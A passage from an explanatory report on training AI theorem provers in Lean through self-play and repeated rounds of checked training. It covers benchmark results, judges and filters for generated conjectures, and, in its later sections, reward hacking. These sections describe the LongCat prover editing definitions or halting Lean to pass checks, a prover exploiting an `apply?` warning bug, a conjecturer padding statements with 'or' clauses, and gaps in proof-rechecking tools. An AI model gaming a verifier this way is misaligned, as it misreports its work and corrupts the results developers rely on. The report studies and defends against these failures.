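To test averaging, they took three checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run and tried four averaging ratios on each. Giving the base model more weight lowered pass@1, while pass@32 was highest at an intermediate ratio. The comparison supports averaging as a way to recover variety with some loss of reliability. Averaging happens after training, so it doesn't make the proofs in that stage's training set any more varied.

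The second prover also trained on new kinds of theorems. When an attempt failed, Lean could extract the unsolved subgoals as separate statements. A language model also wrote easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. This was a step toward the systems in the next section, which invent their own theorems. Lin and colleagues report no separate test of how much these statements contributed.

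The larger version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 88.1% on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem and 92.2% with 8,192. With two rounds of self-correction using Lean's error messages, it solved 86 of PutnamBench's 644 university-level contest problems, with 184 attempts at each. The first Goedel-Prover had solved seven, with 512 attempts at each.

Most of that jump can't be credited to the loop, because the second prover started from newer and more capable language models. Its first training proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose largest version had 671 billion parameters. Some of the improvement therefore came from knowledge outside the loop, as it did with the image filter trained on 60,000 photographs of digits.

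### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied the same idea on a much larger scale. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the company fine-tuned its Gemini language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the *Nature* article on the system, reports that AlphaProof trained on 80 million translated statements.

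If both figures describe the same pool, it held about 80 formal statements for every original problem, so most of them must have been alternative versions of the same problems. Goedel-Prover's results with two styles of translation suggest that such versions are useful for training, but they can't add an area of mathematics that the original million problems lacked.

The training loop combined a language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm that had earlier learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. For each statement, the system searched over possible proof steps in Lean for a proof or disproof. Every verified result reinforced the language model, which could then attempt harder problems. Because disproofs also counted, a statement made false by a translation error could still provide training data.

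At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof also trained during the contest. It generated variations of a contest problem, proved the ones it could, and trained on those proofs, repeating this until it fully solved the original problem. The variations gave it proofs to learn from while its attempts at the original were failing.

This kind of training deliberately narrows the data. A model trained for days on versions of a single problem might get worse at others, which matters little if the developer then returns to the general model but would matter if the specialized model generated the next round of general training data.

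AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, but two problems are too few to show a gap in coverage, and combinatorics may have been harder that year.

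AlphaProof had several defences against narrowing: a large supply of human-written problems in many areas, many versions of each problem, and a search that could find proofs the language model would rarely write on its own. The announcement describes how these parts fit together and suggests that checked training can work at this scale, but it includes no comparison showing what each part contributed.

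### Provers in late 2026

Contest benchmarks no longer separate the best systems well. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11.

Research problems are now the harder test for provers. Early in January 2026, Harmonic's prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 728 on a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle worked from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution found in the literature.

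Later that year, Ju and colleagues used one AI agent to solve a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014, and another to turn the solution into a Lean proof. The Lean proof passed comparator, the stricter checking tool that Lean's manual recommends. In May, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Nexus. According to a co-author's department at Aarhus University, it resolved long-standing open problems with computer-verified proofs.

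*LeanMarathon* (2026) produced complete Lean proofs of all seven target theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems, about 27,000 lines of code in total. As motivation for such proofs, it cites an earlier Google DeepMind project that attempted Erdős problems in ordinary language, where graders found only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions "meaningfully correct". Lean would reject the invalid arguments among the rest, but it would accept a valid proof of a misread problem.

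By October 2026, researchers were comparing provers by the cost of solving such problems. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) compares its prover, h1, with AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problems by the money spent before the first accepted proof. All three systems in the comparison solved five of the six. On the sixth, every attempt by h1 exceeded Lean's time limit.

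These results show that AI systems can find and formally prove new mathematics, but they are weaker evidence about recursive training. The department at Aarhus notes that the strongest systems are typically built around general-purpose models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro, which learn from far more than checked proofs. The agents that solved Anderson's problem used GPT-5.4 and improved their answers through search and feedback, without retraining the model on its own accepted proofs. The checker in such a system guards against wrong answers, but the system's success is little evidence of how repeated training would affect the model.

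### What rising scores leave open

The longer runs are evidence that recursive training does not inevitably degrade a model. The library run went through eight rounds, ended with more than 90% generated data, and improved on held-out theorems at every reported number of attempts. Goedel-Prover's scores also rose fairly consistently over its rounds, and its training set contained no human proofs from mathlib until the sixth round. If a large share of synthetic data were enough to make accuracy collapse, these results should have shown it.

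But the runs avoided the conditions under which collapse is most likely. Polu et al., Wu et al. and Lin et al. all restarted from a fixed model, kept the proofs from earlier rounds and drew on theorems from outside the loop. None of their comparisons removed only the checker. The runs show that combining checking with these other practices can work, but not how much of the protection came from checking.

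A prover's score can also rise while it loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a prover solves 120 of miniF2F's 244 test problems, and its successor solves 25 new ones but fails on 10 that the first could solve. The score still rises from 49% to 55%. A cumulative count of solved theorems would not show the losses at all, because it cannot fall. To detect them, a developer would have to test each new prover on theorems that earlier ones had solved, with enough attempts to distinguish a lost ability from bad luck.

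A prover could continue to prove all the same theorems but in fewer ways. Lin and colleagues found that Goedel-Prover often made a few routine changes to a problem and then finished with `nlinarith`, a tactic that automatically searches for proofs of inequalities. They left open whether this style would be enough for complex reasoning. A prover that depends on one powerful tactic gets the same benchmark credit for each theorem as one that could prove it in five ways.

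## When the system also writes its own theorems

As the earlier runs suggested, a prover that trains only on supplied theorems eventually has few unproved ones left that it can prove. At one point in a run with the Isabelle proof checker, the prover in Dong and Ma's *STP* (2025) made 2.5 million attempts at 79,000 unproved theorems. Only 131 attempts succeeded, or about one in 19,000.

A conjecturer can fill the gap by writing new statements in each round. The prover attempts to prove them, and the proof checker tests every attempt. The prover then trains on the accepted proofs, while the conjecturer trains to write more statements that the prover can prove only occasionally. Researchers call this self-play, after the way programs such as AlphaZero learn games.

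### Hard but solvable

A conjecturer can be rewarded for writing statements that the prover proves only occasionally, such as in 2 of 32 attempts. These statements are provable, and the prover seldom finds their proofs, so training on those proofs can teach it something. Rewarding difficulty alone would favor false statements, which are the hardest to prove, and rewarding provability alone would let the conjecturer keep writing trivial ones such as 1 = 1. As the prover improves, statements it once proved rarely become easy and stop earning reward, so the conjecturer has to write harder ones.

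But "hard" here means only that one particular prover often fails. It can fail because the statement needs a new idea or because the statement is long and confusing, and the reward does not distinguish between these cases.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes Minimo, an early system of this kind that started from only axioms. Its language model began with random weights and had not been trained on human mathematics. To get usable statements, the system let the model choose only tokens that could still lead to a well-formed conjecture. The model learned over five rounds of 200 conjectures each, in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory.

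Minimo also learned from failed searches. A search that misses its goal may still reach other statements, each of which is a theorem with a valid proof. With this extra data, the conjectures became harder and the prover also improved at human-written theorems, whereas the conjecturer collapsed to easy statements without it. But some of the added difficulty came from length. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* cites Minimo as a case where the conjecturer wrote longer and more complicated statements instead of deeper ones.

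### STP and its filters

Dong and Ma applied the idea to a pretrained model and to Lean and Isabelle, where the conjecturer can write almost anything. Their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) uses one model as both conjecturer and prover. As conjecturer, the model receives a theorem it has already proved, the proof, and usually a lemma from that proof, and it writes a related statement. For example, it turned the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1 into the more general claim that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1.

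The prover attempts each conjecture and each unproved theorem from the Lean Workbook 32 times. The conjecturer trains only on statements with one to eight accepted proofs, and a proof counts only if it uses the lemma the conjecturer received. Dong and Ma then apply two more filters.

The "elegancy" filter divides the length of a conjecture's shortest accepted proof by the length of the conjecture, and drops the lowest-scoring 20%. A 300-token statement with a 60-token proof scores 0.2, which suggests padding, while a 50-token statement with a 100-token proof scores 2. Because the cut-off is relative, the filter would still keep 80% of the conjectures if they all became more bloated.

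The other filter addresses loss of variety. In early experiments, the conjectures drifted toward algebraic manipulation within several rounds, even when the seed theorems included number theory. Dong and Ma blame this partly on the many inequalities in the Lean Workbook. To counter the drift, they match each unproved theorem to the most similar conjecture, as judged by the model's internal representations, and give more training weight to conjectures with more matches. This ties the mix of topics to an outside collection, but covers only the topics already in that collection. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) still lists a tendency to concentrate on certain topics as one of STP's shortcomings.

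In the Lean run, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and attempted 241 million proofs over 48 rounds. By the end, it had proved 28.5% of the Lean Workbook theorems, compared with about 13% for the best earlier result from expert iteration. That earlier result came from a different prover, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the conjectures. Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration from STP's starting model, with the same number of attempts per round, and the number of theorems proved grew much faster with STP.

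In the Isabelle run, the prover found a proof for at least 47% of the conjectures at a point when only one in 19,000 of its attempts at the unproved theorems succeeded. Some of the contrast comes from flaws in the supplied theorems. Dong and Ma examined 20 theorems that remained unproved after the Lean run and found that 13 were unprovable, often because of a missing assumption.

Training on conjectures also improved results on outside benchmarks. The table compares STP with its starting model and with DeepSeek's own reinforcement-trained version of that model.

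| Prover | miniF2F, pass@128 | miniF2F, pass@3200 | ProofNet, pass@128 | ProofNet, pass@3200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.4% | 53.3% | 15.9% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement-trained version | 51.6% | 54.9% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| STP, without the benchmarks' practice problems | 57.2% | 61.1% | 18.0% | 23.1% |
| STP, with them | 61.2% | 65.0% | 19.5% | 23.9% |

STP kept its lead over its starting model at 3,200 attempts, so the loop had not made the model more reliable by narrowing the range of problems it could solve, at least on average. The gains were much larger on contest problems than on ProofNet's textbook mathematics. To test how much the conjectures contributed, Dong and Ma retrained the final model without them, and its pass@128 fell by 2.9 points on miniF2F and 2.1 on ProofNet.

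Dong and Ma also periodically retrained from the original model on all the proofs accepted so far, because the prover might otherwise forget skills that recent proofs no longer used. They trained the final model from a similar fresh start, with at most 16 different proofs per statement. STP's success is therefore evidence that self-play can work with filters, restarts and an outside collection of theorems, not that checking alone is enough.

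### Two hundred rounds with a judge

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about what happens to generated theorems in a long run, in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They used DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter prover, to try to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target problems. They drew these problems from the translated statements that Lin and colleagues had collected for Goedel-Prover, after removing theorems that existing provers could prove easily and as many false ones as they could detect.

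In each of about 200 rounds, the conjecturer received each target the prover had not yet solved and wrote one simpler theorem that might help prove it. The prover made eight attempts at every target and every conjecture, and Lean checked each attempt. A conjecture received no reward if all eight attempts failed or if it was among the easiest 30% of that round. Otherwise its reward was 1 minus its success rate, so one success in eight gave 7/8 and four gave 1/2.

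The team then multiplied this reward by a score from the Guide, a judge that was another copy of the same 7B model. The Guide rated how useful the conjecture looked for its target, whether it had unnecessary assumptions and how complicated its conclusion was.

When the team removed the judge and left everything else in place, the conjectures degenerated. The share with a conclusion containing "or" rose to more than 80%, compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. With the judge, both figures stayed close to those of the targets.

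Lean's rules for "or" help explain why such statements pay. To prove "p or q or r", a prover needs to prove only one of the three, but it has to choose which:

```lean
theorem pick (p q r : Prop) (h : q) : p ∨ q ∨ r :=
  Or.inr (Or.inl h)
```

The second line selects the right-hand side of the first "or", then the left-hand side of what remains, and supplies the proof of q. Now suppose a conclusion has eight clauses, one easy to prove and seven false. A prover that picks a clause at random succeeds on average in one attempt out of eight. When exactly one of eight attempts succeeds, the conjecture earns 7/8, the highest reward available, although its proof requires no mathematics new to the prover.

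The conjecturer has found a simple way to make the prover fail often, but every accepted example that results is valid. Lean would accept the proof of the easy clause, and that proof would be correct.

Without the judge, the conjecturer gave the prover far more solvable problems per round, yet the prover solved fewer targets. A developer who tracked only the number of new checked proofs would have concluded that removing the judge helped.

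### What each part of the loop contributed

Bailey and colleagues first tuned three methods on the same targets to find the strongest way to train without a conjecturer. The best was a simple form of reinforcement learning that trains only on accepted proofs of problems that the prover solves in at most half of its attempts. Expert iteration was a close second, and CISPO, a relative of GRPO, did worst.

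They then changed the full loop in four ways. The fitted rates in the table estimate the share of targets the prover would solve if the run continued indefinitely.

| Version of the loop | Result on the targets |
|---|---|
| Full loop | Fitted final rate of 67.1% |
| No judge | Fitted final rate of 65.5% |
| Conjecturer frozen, no judge | Worse than the two above, better than the best reinforcement learning |
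| No target in the conjecturer's prompt, no judge | No better than the best reinforcement learning |
| Full loop, but with CISPO training the prover | No better than CISPO without a conjecturer |

A frozen conjecturer is not trained, so it cannot learn to exploit its reward. AlphaProof did this with a fixed Gemini model, which wrote its variations of contest problems. In Bailey and colleagues' run, however, the prover soon learned to prove most of what the frozen conjecturer could write. Useful problems ran low, and the loop gradually turned into ordinary reinforcement learning.

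The version without a target shows that difficulty alone does little to make a theorem useful. Its conjecturer was told to write any interesting theorem in a random area of mathematics. It learned to write many that were hard but solvable, but these did not help the prover make progress on the targets. This version also lacked the judge, so the effect of removing the target is clearest from a comparison with the version that lacked only the judge. In that comparison, showing the conjecturer a real unsolved problem mattered more than judging the theorems it wrote.

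CISPO failed for a different reason. It quickly made the prover almost deterministic, so eight attempts at a problem tended to be nearly identical. The prover then solved most problems either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it had no signal to learn from. GRPO can cause the same loss of variety among proofs, but here the loss also stops the conjecturer from improving its theorems. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO could still work with a bonus for variety or a penalty for moving away from the original model.

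With the simpler training method, the variety of the prover's output stayed stable throughout the full loop. The team had to add one rule by hand, which gave no reward to any proof containing the tactic `try`, because the prover kept getting stuck in infinite loops with it. Goedel-Prover also came to overuse this tactic.

### How much the degeneration cost

The form of the conjectures collapsed sharply, but the measured loss was small. The fitted final rates with and without the judge differ by 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 of the 3,323 targets.

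Even that difference is uncertain. Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve for the full loop 100 times, using a random half of the data points each time, and the estimated final rate had a standard deviation of about 1.1%. They advise caution about smaller differences. But if both estimates vary independently by 1.1 points, the standard deviation of their difference is about 1.6 points, as large as the difference itself. Refitting one run's data also doesn't show how much the result would change if the team repeated the whole training run.

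Better evidence for the judge comes from the runs themselves, where the full loop was ahead at every point. That constant lead is less decisive than it sounds, because the score counts every target solved so far and an early lead tends to persist.

The full loop's fitted rate was 7% above that of the best reinforcement learning method, and the version without a judge kept most of that advantage. Without the judge, the theorems degenerated but the prover kept improving, though somewhat more slowly, so the run was not model collapse in the sense of a failing prover.

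Timing may explain part of this. The conjecturer began to produce large numbers of long "or" statements only after about four million attempted proofs, when the prover had already benefited from better conjectures. A run several times as long might show more harm, or the prover might stop gaining from the conjectures and learn only from the targets. The fitted curves cannot show which would happen, because extrapolating from them assumes that progress will keep following the same smooth shape.

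The scores also cover only the targets, which the prover was training on, so they don't measure whether 200 rounds of self-play made it better or worse at other theorems. In the full loop, the share of targets solved within a single round of eight attempts rose steadily. This is good evidence against widespread forgetting, though the average can rise even if the prover gets worse at some targets.

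Two of the team's more striking comparisons need similar care. The full loop solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the best reinforcement learning run never solved. But it had made about eight million attempts by then, compared with four million in the reinforcement learning run, and a second reinforcement learning run would probably have solved a few of these targets by luck. The 7B prover also solved more targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version of the model, but its total came from 200 rounds of training on the targets, while the larger model had four attempts at each.

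### A judge that nobody checks

The remedy for degenerate theorems was to have a language model judge whether they were worth proving. Lean played no part in this because it checks only whether proofs are correct. The loop was supposed to rest on mechanical checking, but it therefore came to depend partly on an unverified model.

The judge was not especially capable. DeepSeek had trained the model heavily on Lean, which left it poor at following instructions, and at first only 55% of its ratings were in the requested format. Bailey and colleagues raised this to over 99% by fine-tuning it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini. The fine-tuning may also have passed on some of GPT-4.1 mini's judgement.

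Much of the judge's standard for a good conjecture came from people. The team ran a long test, read the conjectures, noted their faults and told the judge to mark down statements with those faults. Under the final instructions, the judge gives each statement a usefulness score from 0 to 5, then adds up to two points for a simple conclusion and one for having no redundant assumptions. A directly useful lemma with a clean conclusion and no redundant assumptions might score 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If the conclusion contains several unrelated "or" clauses, the score is zero, however useful the lemma looks.

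The low share of "or" statements under the judge therefore shows mainly that the judge followed an instruction about "or" statements. It is weaker evidence that the judge can recognize kinds of bad theorems that nobody has described to it. A conjecturer trained to raise its score might find such a theorem, for example by hiding the same trick in the assumptions or in a new definition. The judge's scores stayed high throughout this run, but they would also be high if the conjecturer had learned to fool the judge.

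Researchers can measure independently whether the conjectures help with the targets. Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 targets that the full loop solved and found that the prover trained on a target's conjectures more often as it approached a solution to that target. This is consistent with the conjectures serving as intermediate steps, but a prover that was improving for any other reason would also solve more conjectures and more targets.

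The team kept the judge frozen but expect this to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the prover learns. They propose training the judge to favour conjectures whose targets the prover solved soon afterwards. Lean's checks on the target proofs would then provide evidence of which conjectures are useful. The approach would still need targets from outside the loop, and the judge could learn nothing from a target until the prover solved it.

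STP's mechanical filters are the main alternative to a judge. When Bailey and colleagues ran STP on the same 3,323 targets, it led at first, but their own loop overtook it after about a million attempted proofs. The two systems also differ in how they train the prover and in whether the conjecturer starts from solved or unsolved theorems, so the result doesn't show that a judge works better than a length filter.

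### When more theorems means very little

Two months after Bailey and colleagues' experiment, Chen and Li's *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* explained how a loop can prove more and more theorems without learning much mathematics. The paper's network, described earlier, links two theorems when every prover does about as well on one as on the other.

Each round begins with a prover that reliably proves nearly all of its training theorems. The conjecturer picks a random neighbour of each one. By the definition of a connection, the prover has a fair chance of proving that neighbour, so a modest number of attempts should yield a proof that the checker accepts. The next prover trains on these new theorems and becomes reliable on them, and the process repeats one step further out.

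Whether the number of provable theorems explodes or creeps upward depends on the shape of the network. The condition for exponential growth is that, for any finite set of theorems, at least a fixed share 1/κ of their connections lead out of the set. (A connection between two theorems inside the set counts twice, once for each end.) If ε is the share of training theorems on which a new prover may fail, the number of theorems it can prove after t rounds is at least a constant times

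[(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t).

The bound grows if ε is below 1/(2κ²). Suppose every theorem has three neighbours and the network branches like a tree, without loops. A connected group of n theorems then has 3n connection ends, of which n + 2, always more than a third, lead outside the group. So κ is 3, and with ε at 1% the bound grows by about 10% a round, or roughly 12,000-fold in 100 rounds.

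If the theorems form a single line instead, a block of n neighbours has only two connections leading outside, however large the block is. The share of its connections that lead outside is 1/n, which falls toward zero as n grows, so the condition fails. A random walk along such a line typically gets only about 100 places from its start in 10,000 steps.

The theorem assumes that, in every round, a prover trained on enough proved theorems will become reliable on nearly all theorems of the same kind. It therefore concerns only how far a conjecturer can lead a prover that keeps learning properly, not whether recursive training damages the prover.

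Exponential growth can also be worthless. If the prover can already prove a theorem P, the conjecturer can add either of two irrelevant clauses to get "P or Q" and "P or R". If it does the same to each result, round t produces 2ᵗ new statements, all of which follow from P. If one extra clause barely changes any prover's chance of success, these statements form a branching tree that satisfies the condition. Every proof passes the checker, but the prover has learned only one theorem. The paper's own example of such growth is a set of increasingly complicated arithmetic problems.

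As a better goal, the paper proposes counting all theorems within τ steps of one the prover can prove, where τ is a small number the developer chooses. The idea is that a prover could reach those theorems with a little extra reasoning. If two provers can each prove six theorems, but the first prover's are all in one cluster and the second's are spread over two, the second has far more theorems within reach.

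Counting every reachable theorem would be impractical, so the paper uses a substitute measure that depends on the training theorems. A random walk starts at a random training theorem and takes τ steps, ending at each theorem with probability q₁, q₂, and so on. If all theorems have the same number of neighbours, the measure is proportional to 1/(q₁² + q₂² + …). For example, if there are two clusters of 100 theorems each and the walk spreads evenly over the cluster it starts in, the formula gives 100 when all the training theorems are in one cluster and 200 when they are divided equally between the two. The paper proves that a high value of the measure guarantees many reachable theorems.

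A conjecturer can use this measure to choose among neighbours, preferring those whose surroundings overlap least. In an idealized network of tightly knit clusters of 1,000 theorems, each linked to four other clusters, a random move leaves the current cluster about 0.4% of the time, while a conjecturer using the measure leaves it about 80% of the time. The formal guarantee covers only highly regular networks like this one, though according to the paper, similar gains are plausible in other clustered networks.

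The measure would not detect the padded statements, however. Where the condition for exponential growth holds, every finite set of theorems has a large number of others within a few steps, so any such set scores as diverse. In the tree of "or" clauses, those nearby theorems are more padding. To exclude them, whoever draws the network would have to decide to count "P or Q" and "P or R" as the same theorem, since the framework does not specify whether they are.

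## When the pipeline accepts a proof that proves nothing

The degenerate theorems in self-play at least had valid proofs. Premise 4, that whatever the checking pipeline accepts is a real proof of its formal statement, fails when an invalid proof passes and enters the training data. A model that learns to write such proofs is reward hacking, which means earning reward by passing a check without doing the intended task. Models have done this in ordinary coding tasks and in training runs that used Lean.

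### The trusted parts of a pipeline

The kernel checks a proof of a theorem whose meaning depends partly on the rest of the file. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Meituan, illustrates this with a competition problem about the divisors of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. Suppose the file defines the year as 2025 on a separate line, and a prover changes that line to 15. The difference is then always zero, and since every number divides zero, the problem becomes trivial. The theorem's text has not changed, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof because it proves the theorem as the file now defines it.

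A file can also contain axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's three standard axioms are harmless, but a theorem that uses any other axiom is only as reliable as that axiom.

Compiled computation is a less obvious risk. The kernel can evaluate a calculation by logical rules, but this is slow. The tactic `native_decide` instead runs the calculation as compiled code and records the answer as an axiom. The proof then depends on the compiler being correct and on every fast replacement for a Lean function matching that function's logical definition.

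In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported a case where Lean's definition of a string function disagreed with the compiled code (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). For one unusual input, the definition gave an empty string and the compiled code gave a non-empty one. Using both results produces a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Lean's editor put its usual check marks beside a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on this contradiction, while the genuine formal proof that Anthropic had announced takes 13 million lines.

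The last trusted part is the script that sends the file to Lean and interprets the reply. *Prover Agent* (2025) lists bugs that can cause a pipeline to accept invalid proofs, including one in REPL, a program that relays code and messages between scripts and Lean. Its team re-ran the tests of a Goedel-Prover-V2 model to get reliable baseline scores.

### A prover that learned to edit the file

In March 2026, Meituan's LongCat team released a prover with 560 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the share of training attempts that passed rose sharply around step 80. The team investigated and found that the prover was cheating. Like similar open-source pipelines, the team's pipeline checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem's text was intact. The prover could write anything else in the file, because legitimate proofs often need extra lemmas, definitions and imports.

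The team identified nine kinds of cheating. Some changed the theorem or the definitions behind it, and some added an assumption not in the problem. Others made Lean stop before it reached the theorem, or interfered with how Lean read and checked the file.

To close these loopholes, the team wrote a parser that compares the whole submitted file's structure with the original problem's. They then resumed training from the step-80 model with the repaired check in the reward. Finally, they had the step-100 model from the original run and the step-96 model from the repaired run write proofs for 1,024 training problems.

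| Checks passed | Step 100, original reward | Step 96, repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Theorem's text is also intact | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Rest of the file also passes the repaired check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

In the original run, 713 of the 999 proofs that the old pipeline accepted failed the repaired check. The old score also ranked the two models in the wrong order. A developer relying on it would have chosen the step-100 model, which produced 213 fewer valid proofs.

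Cheating had therefore replaced real proofs as well as adding false ones. The step-100 model had not necessarily lost the ability to prove the other theorems, since it may have cheated on problems it could have solved. The team gives no comparable figures for step 80, so it is unclear whether the number of valid proofs fell during those 20 steps or rose less than it could have.

Recovery was incomplete. Of the 702 proofs by the repaired model that passed the old checks, 203 failed the new one. Training had resumed from about the point where the surge began, so the model probably started with some of the habit, and 16 steps may have been too few to remove it. Some of the 203 may also have been legitimate proofs with additions that the stricter check forbids.

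### The missing warning

An earlier case went unnoticed until after publication. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported that the prover's 7B version had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that its 671B version had not, raising the combined total from 49 to 62 out of 658. The paper attributed these extra solutions to a skill discovered through reinforcement learning, because the smaller model often used lemmas about the sizes of finite sets and the larger one did not.

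Some of these proofs were incomplete because they contained `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for useful lemmas while someone is working on a proof. Leaving it in is equivalent to leaving a `sorry`, and Lean normally warns about it. Because of a bug, Lean sometimes gave no warning or error, so the proof counted as a success even though Lean had not stored the theorem.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. *LeanTree* (2025) names two of the Putnam proofs and suggests that the smaller model had learned to exploit the bug during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek corrected its results in the second version of its paper, according to *Prover Agent*.

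The kernel had not accepted anything false. On Lean Zulip (2025), the Lean community's forum, the developer Kim Morrison called the fault a user interface bug, since nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. But Jason Rute pointed out there that such a proof also passed ordinary checks by Lean's editor, a normal build and lean4checker. Lean4checker rechecks stored proofs, so it missed the fault because Lean had not stored the theorem.

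Accounts differ on when the bug ended. Morrison says version 4.12 was the last affected, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it lasted until 4.20. In August 2026, Vamshi and Yang reported in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* that similar proofs still passed a common pipeline, which compiled each proof in version 4.15 and searched its text for `sorry`. They also had Lean list the axioms behind every accepted proof, which revealed any hidden `sorry`.

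The table shows how many of PutnamBench's 659 problems DeepSeek's 7B model appeared to solve before and after this audit. The guided search broke problems into subgoals and used Lean's checks to decide which to pursue.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
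| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With independent attempts, quadrupling the budget appeared to add five solved problems, but after the audit the gain was only one. Earlier sections measured coverage with scores at large numbers of attempts. Those scores were the most inflated here, because extra attempts also gave the model more chances to hit the loophole.

The audit found no hidden `sorry` in the accepted proofs of two other provers, including Goedel-Prover-V2's 8B version. Vamshi and Yang recommend kernel-level auditing whenever a model's count of accepted proofs rises unusually. They don't blame the guided search for producing more false proofs, but the search did count each false acceptance as a success when allocating its next attempts.

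### How a false proof spreads

In a training loop, an accepted false proof becomes a training example and makes similar proofs more likely. A trick can spread quickly because it passes more often than honest attempts do. Suppose 1% of a prover's attempts use a trick that always passes, and 30% of its honest attempts pass. The trick then accounts for 3.3% of accepted proofs. If the next prover uses the trick as often as it appears in the training data and is otherwise unchanged, the ratio of tricks to honest attempts grows by a factor of 3.3 every round.

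| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the trick | Attempts accepted | Attempts that are real proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% | 27% |
| 4 | 55% | 69% | 13% |
| 6 | 93% | 95% | 2% |

The acceptance rate rises slowly at first, which looks like ordinary progress, and then surges, as it did in the LongCat run.

Keeping one proof per theorem, as the first Goedel-Prover did, would slow this spread among easy theorems. It would not help with statements that have no valid proof, because any proof accepted for them would rely on a trick. If that prover had used a trick in 1% of its attempts, it would have used the trick at least once in 16 attempts at about 15% of statements. The roughly 700,000 statements it left unproved, many of them mistranslations, could then have produced about 100,000 false proofs in one round.

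Some remedies for lost variety could make fake proofs more common. The unlikeliness reward favors rare accepted proofs, and a newly discovered trick for fooling the checker is rare. In self-play, a conjecturer can get the highest reward for a statement with one accepted proof in eight attempts, even if the statement is false and the proof is fake.

False proofs of this kind are also more harmful than the noise-like errors in Feng and colleagues' theory, because a model trained on them learns the same shortcut from each one.

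A trick could also pass from one developer's model to another's. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 supplied the first training proofs for the second Goedel-Prover, but the audit of the 8B version found no sign that the `apply?` trick had come with them.

### Rechecking tools and their gaps

A list of a theorem's axioms exposes a hidden `sorry`, invented axioms, and compiled code, including the code behind Trail of Bits' proof. It would not expose a changed definition, since a proof based on one may use only standard axioms. Rute argued on Lean Zulip that a rechecking tool should not rely on Lean's own command for listing axioms, because that command is also interface code and may have bugs.

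Since Lean 4.29, each theorem that uses `native_decide` gets its own separately named axioms, so a developer who wants to allow the tactic may put a name pattern in the list of permitted axioms. Axiom Math's *verify proof* advises against this for untrusted code, because an adversary could give a malicious axiom a matching name.

Lean4checker reads the compiled files that Lean saves and runs their proofs through the kernel again. This catches theorems that a program added to Lean's records without a kernel check. It doesn't check whether a theorem means what it should, and a deliberately malformed file could make it give a wrong result.

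SafeVerify, another tool, compares a submission's compiled file with a reference file. Rute noted on Lean Zulip that it trusts any files the submission imports. According to its description on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it doesn't protect against code that alters other files during compilation. In January 2026, James Hanson wrote on Lean Zulip about a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that SafeVerify had accepted.

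Comparator closes several of these gaps by keeping untrusted code away from the final check. According to its page on Reservoir, it builds the trusted statement and the submission in sandboxes, which restrict what their code can do, and exports both as data. It then checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both, so a submission with a redefined year would fail. Comparator should also catch the `apply?` bug, in which Lean never stores the theorem, because it looks for the theorem in the exported data, though Ammanamanchi and colleagues doubt that it covers this case.

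Even with comparator, a developer has to trust Lean's logic and kernel, the sandbox, comparator's code and the person who wrote the trusted statement. Strict tools can also reject valid proofs over trivial differences. Comparator and lean4checker cannot check proofs that use compiled computation, so requiring either tool excludes honest uses of `native_decide` along with dishonest ones. An example in the LongCat report uses `native_decide` only to calculate that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24.

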